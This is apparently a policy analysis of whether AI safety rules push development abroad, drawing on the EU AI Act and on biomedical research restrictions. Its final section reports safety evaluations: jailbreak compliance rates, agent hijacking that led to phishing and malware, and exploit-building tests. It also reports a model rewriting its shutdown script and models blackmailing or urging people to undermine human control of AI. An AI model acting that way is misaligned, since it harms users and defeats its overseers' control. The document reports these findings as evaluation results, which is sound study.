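In the best-known threat to leave the EU, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that the draft could push innovative firms to move abroad.

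Altman was talking about withdrawing a service, while the executives were talking about relocating development, which the Act gives companies little reason to do. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established. A start-up that moves from Berlin to San Francisco and keeps its German customers has the same duties as before. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before their release. To escape the Act, a company has to give up its European customers, which costs much more than moving a laboratory.

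No large AI developer has publicly closed European research because of the Act. This is only limited evidence that the Act has not driven development elsewhere, because Europe had little frontier development to lose in 2023, and founders who set up in California instead of Europe are not counted as departures. High energy prices and scarce investment would also push founders to leave, so even an accurate count of those who emigrated would not isolate the law's effect. The Act's rules for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply, so any departures they cause may still be to come.

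### The AI Act's current dates

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duties on staff AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
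| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for the rules already in effect, including those on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition for some providers to make generated content identifiable |
| August 2, 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
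| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The original law would have applied the first set of high-risk rules in August 2026 and the second a year later. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up their systems. This is an administrative explanation for the delay, but lobbying about competitiveness surely played some part. The regulation also replaces a strict duty to ensure staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

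These dates limit what the European cases can show about safety rules. The provisions most relevant to displacement require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. They have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Every delay in the table except Siri AI's began before then, and Apple blamed that one on the DMA. Companies may have held products back in anticipation of the Act, but the laws they named were already in force.

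The December ban on sexual deepfakes is an early test of a rule aimed at a specific harm. It covers providers that sell tools intended for making such images, and those whose tools foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. It also forbids businesses and other professional users from making such images with AI. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a private user who switches to a foreign tool does not break this rule but may still be breaking national criminal law.

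### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also make companies more careful about products they sell elsewhere, the opposite of displacement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Companies sometimes adopt the EU's standard everywhere because running two versions costs more than complying once, and other governments sometimes copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call these the de facto and de jure effects. They point to the GDPR, which changed products in several countries outside the EU and influenced other governments' privacy laws. When the AI Act was still a proposal, they judged both effects likely for parts of the EU's AI rules and thought the EU would have more influence abroad than the US or China.

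A company's choice depends largely on whether it can cheaply make a European version. Apple can switch off Siri AI by region, and Meta could leave European posts out of its training data, so nothing changed for the rest of the world. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before release should therefore have more effect outside Europe than a requirement about how a phone feature works, because a single test covers every customer.

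Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of its training data. The company did not credit the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, but the timing suggests that the regulator may have influenced the change. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it but must still meet the Act's duties while it sells in the EU.

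South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024. It sets separate duties for high-impact systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction looks partly right so far, but several large companies had published safety policies before the EU's AI Act required them to, and might have run the same tests without it.

The Brussels effect depends on a company wanting European customers. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy, and a developer that earns nothing in the EU can ignore a fine more easily than Google can. The effect is strongest on large firms with European revenue, which are mostly not the companies that critics of displacement worry about.

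## Biomedical research that moved abroad after restrictions

Threats to move AI development out of Europe have so far led to little measurable movement. Biomedical research offers better evidence, because governments have restricted particular experiments several times since 2001 and the affected scientists usually published what they did next. Economists have estimated the effect of restrictions statistically only for embryonic stem cells. For the other cases, the evidence is a few births and the dates of some grants.

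### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of cell in the body, and scientists normally have to destroy an embryo to obtain them. Laboratories keep the cells growing and share them as cell lines. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work physically separate from anything federally funded. But federal money paid for most basic biomedical research at American universities, so the limit mattered. President Obama lifted it in March 2009.

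*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) gives the most careful estimate of how the Bush policy affected American research. For 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, it counts the citing papers by American and foreign authors each year until 2007. It does the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not restrict. If American scientists fell behind foreign ones on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

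Overall, American output was an estimated 35% to 40% below the expected level. Relative to foreign output, it was about 51% too low in 2001, 59% too low in 2002 and 2003, and 29% too low from 2004 to 2007. The gap was widest in 2003 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The size of the fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to the August policy, because most papers published that year came from work started earlier. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration froze stem cell grant applications. They accept that this uncertainty may have caused some of the damage usually blamed on the policy.

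The 41% shortfall measures American papers relative to foreign ones, so it is not the share of research that moved abroad. American and foreign scientists had cited the core papers about equally often before 2001. If American output then fell by 41% and none of the lost work reappeared abroad, the gap would be 41%. The gap would also be 41% if American output fell by only 26% and all of the lost work reappeared abroad, raising foreign output by 26%. The model's other results fit the first case better, since foreign output on stem cells did not rise significantly compared with foreign output on RNA interference. Sixteen core papers are too few to rule out a modest rise, so nobody can say precisely what share of the lost work moved, but it was probably well below all of it.

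Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, described the gap between American and foreign output while it was still growing. They found 132 papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American laboratories clearly published fewer of these papers than foreign ones did. American institutions were still entering the field, however. Of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, close to the American share of all the institutions involved.

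Only 19 of the 132 papers used or created cell lines that the federal government would not fund. Bush's policy therefore probably allowed most of the research that American scientists failed to publish. The policy seems to have discouraged scientists from entering a controversial field, as well as cutting off money for new lines.

### Whether the scientists left

Newspapers expected stem cell scientists to emigrate. One example was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He had decided to go before Bush's announcement and blamed political uncertainty for his move.

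In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) reports a survey of American stem cell scientists from autumn 2005 with 365 usable responses. About 34% of the laboratory heads said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of laboratory heads in less contentious fields. These figures include moves within the United States. Another article based on the same survey, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as those in less contentious fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions and that people do not accept every offer.

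Few stem cell researchers seem to have accepted job offers from abroad. Publication records show that departures from the United States among embryonic stem cell researchers jumped in 2003, but the increase was not statistically significant and soon reversed. After 2004 these researchers were less likely to leave than other life scientists. By then they had a domestic alternative, since Californians had voted in November 2004 to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years. About 34% of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported to Levine were in California, compared with 11% of those reported by the other biomedical researchers.

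State money came too late to start the recovery. American output began to recover in 2004, and New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005. Furman and colleagues instead point to private donors and foreign collaborators. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million by 2006. Scientists with access to such donors or collaborators could continue much as before, while the rest turned to other work. Output from the 25 leading American research universities fell by about 33% on average and then recovered almost completely, while output from other American institutions fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

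### Funding limits and legal bans

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found that the restrictions had no significant overall effect on American research. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) also found that the American contribution had stayed high. These findings conflict less with Furman's than they seem to, because scientists published so few papers in the early 2000s that three bad years barely change the decade's total. *The race is on* reports a later American slowdown, between 2008 and 2010, but Obama had lifted the limit by then, so the policy is a poor explanation for it.

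Vakili and colleagues also grouped other countries by whether their laws or prevailing norms constrained the research. This comparison is more informative than the American total. The table gives each group's share of papers from the late 1990s to 2010.

| | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
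| Countries with constraints, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Constrained countries had less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their record in the other two fields would suggest. Flexible countries had far more than expected. Israel and Singapore did especially well, though both entered the field early and might have done well anyway. If the difference reflects policy, constraints on the research itself moved much more of it across borders than the American limit on one source of funding did.

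The creation of new cell lines, which Bush had targeted, suffered most within the United States. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that Americans had almost lost their ability to compete in this work while staying strong in the field as a whole. According to Vakili and colleagues, it accounted for less than 10% of embryonic stem cell papers, and countries with flexible policies had a much larger share of it in 2002–2005 than of the field overall. Americans also collaborated with those countries most often on this kind of work. The displacement rate was therefore much higher for the restricted activity than for the field as a whole.

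Whether this displacement did harm depends on what one thought was wrong with the research. Someone who objects to destroying embryos will think it equally bad in Britain and the United States, so the relative risk is 1. From that view, the policy achieved something to the extent that some of the work never resumed elsewhere. Someone worried about careless science had little reason to object to a move to Britain, which *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* describes as permissive but highly regulated, with strict licensing of cell lines. South Korea's record was worse. Its best-known stem cell scientist, Hwang Woo-suk, faked two celebrated papers and used eggs from junior members of his own laboratory. But Hwang was a Korean scientist with Korean funding, and he would probably have done the same whatever Bush had decided.

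The main destinations did not tighten their rules in response to American scientists' interest. Britain already had its licensing system, and Germany relaxed its rules by letting its scientists import embryonic stem cell lines created before May 2007, rather than only those created before January 2002.

The delay to American research lasted about six years, including about three at its worst. During that time, Japanese scientists led by Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary adult cells into cells with almost the same abilities as embryonic stem cells, first in mice in 2006 and then in humans in 2007. This reduced the need for embryos, so the delay may have permanently prevented the destruction of some, though Bush could not have counted on that.

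### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The resulting child has DNA from three people, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

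The United Kingdom passed a law in 2015 that lets licensed clinics perform mitochondrial donation, with approval for each patient. The United States effectively banned it that December, when Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using its funding to consider, or even acknowledge, any application for research in which an embryo receives a heritable genetic modification. Clinics cannot lawfully perform the procedure without the FDA's permission, which the agency is unable to give under this condition.

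In September 2016 John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement in Mexico. The boy's parents were a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Zhang said he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. But a Mexican federal regulation allowed research on assisted reproduction only for otherwise untreatable infertility, and Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, concluded that Zhang's team had broken it.

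Zhang's team later reported in its scientific paper that it had manipulated the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to its branch in Guadalajara, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in an update. The mother also returned to New York to give birth. Only the transfer of an embryo to her uterus took place in Mexico.

The boy was born on April 6, 2016, so the transfer must have taken place in the summer of 2015, months before Congress passed the ban that is widely remembered as the cause. Members of the House had already proposed the ban, but the FDA had been telling clinics since 2001 that they needed its permission for similar techniques, so Zhang was avoiding an approval process that already existed. Johnson and Bowman (2022), in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, report that the FDA sent him a letter listing his violations four months after the paper came out, but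 named no specific penalties and took no further action.

In 2003 a team that included Zhang reported a pregnancy in China from a related technique, but none of the three fetuses survived. China's health ministry quickly banned the technique as an infertility treatment. A clinic in Kyiv, Ukraine, announced a birth in January 2017 and then formed a company with Zhang's team. The company charged Ukrainians about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. At least nine children were born there in the first few years.

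Regulation also led a Spanish company, Embryotools, to run a trial in Greece. Spain required a favourable report from a national commission and then approval from the regional or local health authorities, while Greece's regulator could approve a trial directly. The Greek trial treated 25 women for infertility and had produced at least five births by October 2020.

This adds up to roughly 15 children in about five years, few of them from couples who would otherwise have gone to an American clinic. The displacement was small in absolute terms, but its rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many treatments American clinics would have offered.

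The clinics varied widely in how careful they were. The Greek clinic had approval from the national regulator and a hospital ethics board before it started. In Ukraine, the National Academy of Sciences gave ethical approval nearly two years after the first birth. Zhang's team had ethics board approval in Mexico but not in New York, where it did the risky part. According to *Mitochondrial replacement by genome transfer in human oocytes*, between 2% and 9% of the boy's mitochondria were faulty, depending on the tissue, and he was healthy at seven months. His parents have since declined further testing of his mitochondria unless it would help him medically. That is their right, but it means doctors learned less from the first birth than they might have.

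Mexico did not tighten its rules, but Chan, Palacios-González and Medina Arellano (2017) warned in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* that the publicity around Zhang's work had helped conservative groups that wanted it to, and that a backlash would mainly hurt Mexican scientists who could not afford to go elsewhere. They quote Zhang's remark that his technique was "very much like an iPhone that's designed in California and assembled in China". *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction* later described the practice in Mexico as still lacking legal regulation.

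The American ban delayed treatment in the United States indefinitely and prevented trials in the meantime. In 2016 a National Academies panel recommended cautious trials, limited at first to male embryos so that the change would not pass to later generations, but the FDA could not consider one. Britain also moved slowly, but its clinic was preparing to treat patients. The British regulator confirmed the first births in 2023, and doctors in Newcastle reported on eight healthy babies in July 2025. Zhang was first by about seven years, but his results were much less useful to other doctors than the British ones.

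### Edited embryos

In November 2018 journalists discovered that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born as a result. A third child was born later. The embryos came from couples in which the father had HIV, and He had tried to disable a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. There are simpler ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV, so the children faced the risk of unintended mutations for little benefit.

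He Jiankui's work is weak evidence that restrictions displace research to China, though people sometimes cite it as proof. He trained in the United States and returned to China in 2012, before anyone had edited a human embryo, and he recruited Chinese couples. No American project moved to his laboratory. His work also broke 2003 Chinese guidelines that forbade gene editing in fertility treatment.

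He Jiankui's experiment was plainly less careful than any that a British or American regulator would have approved. Johnson and Bowman list inadequate ethical review, poor consent procedures and secrecy among the complaints, and most reports suggest that the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know they had been edited. The Chinese guidelines had little legal force, and officials had not kept up with the growth of fertility clinics.

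China then tightened its rules. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Prosecutors had to charge him with practising medicine without a licence, because breaking the guidelines was not a crime. New regulations on heritable editing came out in 2019, and at the end of 2020 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases. Its rules were then at least as strict as those of most countries that scientists might have left.

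In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry said it was too early, and he did not go ahead.

Those now looking for a permissive country are mostly American companies. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million, had looked into places where embryo editing is allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was reportedly considering Honduras. Both were still planning, and Preventive said it would not try to create a baby unless its research showed that editing was safe. These plans are much closer to displacement in the strict sense than He's experiment was, because the companies are American and the American ban gives them an obvious reason to look abroad. The destinations would also have less experience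 of regulating the technique than Britain does.

Restrictions seem to have delayed the use of embryo editing to produce children by several years. Between He's announcement and the reports of 2025, nobody announced another birth from an edited embryo. During that time, scientists developed techniques that avoid cutting both strands of DNA, a source of many unintended changes. He's prison sentence and the outrage over his work explain part of the delay. Another reason is that few parents need the technique, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

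### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, some of which can make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and smallpox in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the pause stopped 21 projects and the agency later allowed ten of them to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such proposals individually.

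After the covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, critics argued that the pause had pushed dangerous coronavirus research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The claim concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied animal viruses. About $600,000 of it went to the Wuhan institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | Scientists from Wuhan and EcoHealth report growing a live SARS-like bat virus |
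| June 1, 2014 | The NIH grant to EcoHealth begins, with Wuhan as a partner |
| October 17, 2014 | The pause begins |
| July 2016 | The NIH decides that EcoHealth's plan to combine parts of bat viruses is not covered by the pause |
| December 19, 2017 | The pause ends |
| July 2019 | The NIH renews the grant |
| April 2020 | The NIH terminates the grant |

The United States paid for risky work in Wuhan while the pause was in force, as critics have said. The NIH approved the combined viruses on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if any of them grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice became sicker with a combined virus than with the original, and the NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress in 2024 that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the general sense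 of the term, though not the kind that its rules covered. In January 2025, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. If a foreign partner received looser supervision than an American laboratory, the pause could have made that partner more attractive.

The dates nevertheless count heavily against the claim that the pause caused the work to move. The grant began four and a half months before the pause, and Wuhan was part of it from the start. The pause also applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so sending a project to China did not avoid it. American scientists received similar exemptions. The NIH let Ralph Baric's laboratory in North Carolina finish a study of a combined bat virus, which it published in 2015. The Wuhan institute also had Chinese funding and its own reasons to study these viruses, since the SARS outbreak of 2002 had started in China.

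The best-known influenza projects suggest that scientists mostly waited out the American pause. Ron Fouchier's laboratory was already in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had laboratories in both Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both had a foreign base from which to continue with other funding, yet the contested experiments restarted only after the US government approved them again in 2019. The documented displacement from the pause is therefore close to zero. This conclusion does not depend on how the COVID-19 pandemic started, which remains in dispute. A laboratory accident in Wuhan would be evidence about the safety of the work there, but it would not show that the American pause had caused that work.

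Safety in Wuhan seems to have been weaker. Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research there, said that her group did some of it at the second of four biosafety levels, while Baric's group used the stricter third level for comparable viruses. China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020, which took effect the following April. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, closing the route that the critics had worried about.

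The pause lasted a little over three years. Officials used it for its stated purpose, to commission a study of risks and benefits and write a review procedure. People still disagree about whether the procedure was good.

### What made moving easy or hard

Materials moved easily in all these fields. A frozen embryo can travel from New York to Guadalajara in a flask, and Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 67% of the early stem cell papers used lines from a single institute in Wisconsin, which shipped them around the world. Almost anyone could get the lines that Bush's policy allowed, which may be one reason so little work had to move.

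Skilled people moved much less easily. Before 2001, only a handful of laboratories could create and maintain human embryonic stem cells, and a scientist who left one lost the colleagues who made the work possible. In Levine's survey, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution as the most important factor in a move, while 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Americans could use foreign laboratories through collaboration without giving up their own, and almost 30% of American embryonic stem cell papers had a foreign co-author.

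Private money allowed many scientists to stay, but it drew some fertility treatment abroad, because patients pay for it and a clinic can move to whichever country allows it. Reputation and journals also had less influence in fertility medicine. Several journals refused He's paper, and an academic scientist who cannot publish has little reason to do the experiment. The clinic in Kyiv had published no peer-reviewed report of its trial by August 2021 but could still charge for treatment. Zhang did publish, and his paper gave the FDA the evidence that he had done the work in New York. Scientists who want recognition have to reveal what they did, so their evasions are easier to detect than those of a business that only needs customers.

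AI development resembles the fertility clinics more than the stem cell laboratories in this respect. Companies pay for most of it, so a limit on public funding would have little effect, and a developer can sell a model without any journal's approval. Model weights also cross borders more easily than cell lines. But training a frontier model takes a team of experienced people, who may be as reluctant to leave their colleagues as the stem cell scientists were. The biomedical cases therefore suggest that many frontier researchers would first look for a way to keep working at home. The cases are less reassuring about small groups. Zhang needed one clinic abroad and He needed a few colleagues, and removing the safeguards from an existing model takes no more resources than their work did.

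## How much weaker the safeguards are where use goes

Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model is easy, but most people use the model as it comes, through a chatbot or a hosting company, so the strength of its original safeguards still matters. That strength varies a lot between developers.

Most of the figures quoted on this come from CAISI, which is not neutral. It is part of the US Commerce Department, and when it assessed DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". Its findings are still worth taking seriously, partly because a safety organisation in Beijing has ranked developers similarly.

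### CAISI's three assessments

In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

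CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A hijacked agent mostly harms the person who chose it, which makes this a different danger from the one in the jailbreaking test.

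Ten months later, the results for GLM-5.2 were much less lopsided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of the model's safeguards against hacking. In the first, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In the second, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. Security researchers do the same kind of work legitimately, so refusing would not always be right, but a criminal would get the same help.

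On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

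CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, mainly of its abilities, in July 2026 and updated it in August. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

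UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on a simulated attack against a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work, and the model finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this suggests a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to banks.

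For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models that the public cannot normally get, without the filters that their developers run on top of them. For the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI switched the filters back on for the American models and ran the Chinese ones on its own servers with no added filters. This is a fair comparison of what a person gets by downloading GLM-5.2 instead of paying for Claude. It is less fair as a judgment of the companies, because Z.ai's own service might have filters that CAISI did not test.

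### Evaluators outside the US government

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, monitors models from 15 developers around the world. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for their safeguards. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. Going by the headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

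DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August 2026 version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. The results were unflattering enough to make this believable. In the relevant tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time without safety filters and 12% of the time with them.

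Concordia AI also attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reported that safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and that adding filters improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points. With filters, V4 Pro did as well as comparable open-weight models or better. Its dangerous abilities were below the state of the art in all five areas tested, though it could still help people find and exploit software flaws. The model often recognised that it was in a test, so its behaviour elsewhere could be worse.

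Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's latest model in October. The group found better safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable shutdown software and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

A smaller audit gives good reason to distrust any single score. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran the same model on Moonshot AI's own service, with its filter and the model's reasoning on, and on another company's servers with both off. In a staged scenario that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% on the other. It tried to persuade people to undermine human control of AI in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on the other. Because Agarwal changed the filter and the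 reasoning setting together, the audit cannot separate their effects.

Moonshot's filter was also crude. In this test, its service refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones, while the model weights without the service refused 86.5% and 4%. This weakens the complaint that American filters drive customers to Chinese models, at least for customers of Moonshot's own service.

The audit's ranking of models depends on the test, too. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst in the blackmail scenario, at 98%, and best on a standard set of jailbreaks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst. That contradicts CAISI's pattern. One person ran the audit, with 100 runs per scenario and some old comparison models, so it does not overturn the larger evaluations.

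### What open weights remove and what developers choose

Any developer that publishes weights, in any country, gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Monitoring can catch use that a model doesn't refuse. In Agarwal's audit, OpenAI's systems answered the requests in a biology test normally, but OpenAI later revoked the account for prohibited biological use. A test that only counts refusals would miss this safeguard. Monitoring can also lead to mistaken bans, as it did here, because Agarwal was doing safety research.

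A developer chooses how much to test its model, what to train it to refuse, and what to promise to do about risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. The table separates these choices from the effect of how the model is distributed.

| Way of using the model | Can the developer ban users or withdraw it? | Safeguards as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or ChatGPT | Yes | Strong in most comparisons |
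| Grok on the social network X | Yes | Weak on sexual images until mid-January 2026 |
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service | Yes | Strict filter that blocks much harmless use |
| Kimi K3 on another company's servers | No, though the host could ban users | Refused most unsafe prompts, did not stop exploit writing |
| Downloaded gpt-oss (American) | No | Probably strong under common jailbreaks |
| Downloaded DeepSeek R1-0528 (Chinese) | No | Weak under common jailbreaks |

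The comparison between gpt-oss and DeepSeek is the most useful, since both have open weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests, and DeepSeek's with 95% to 100%. If gpt-oss was in that American range, DeepSeek could have trained its models to refuse far more without giving up open weights. OpenAI also retrained a copy of gpt-oss before release to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. But once someone removes the safeguards, gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models differ only in their abilities.

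A comparison by Ubicloud, a cloud vendor, suggests that a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of safety among open-weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.6 across five safety benchmarks and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9, but Kimi was effectively level with Claude. Ubicloud ran the tests itself, and it warns that similar averages can hide large differences on individual benchmarks.

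Closed American products can also have weak safeguards. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited image requests to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

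Open-weight image models had made similar pictures possible for years, but Grok let people make them by replying to any photograph on a huge social network, without a Chinese model or a powerful computer. Still, xAI could change Grok for everyone within weeks, which the developer of a downloadable image model could not have done.

### Published safety policies

xAI had a published risk policy when this happened. Its August 2025 framework even set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, but it dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A plan can be specific and still leave out the harm that actually occurs.

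DeepSeek, which like xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's grading, published its own policy on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will rate each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The rating compares the model with the best open-weight and the best closed model available.

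| Rating in a risk area | Ability | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least level with the best open-weight model, below the best closed ones | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce risk, ethics committee approval |
| L3 | At least level with the best closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, ethics committee approval |

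DeepSeek will test every model without its server-side filters before publishing the weights, since the filters do not come with a download. This is the right test for displacement because it measures what people elsewhere will receive. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts if it sees a need. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analyses for the strongest models.

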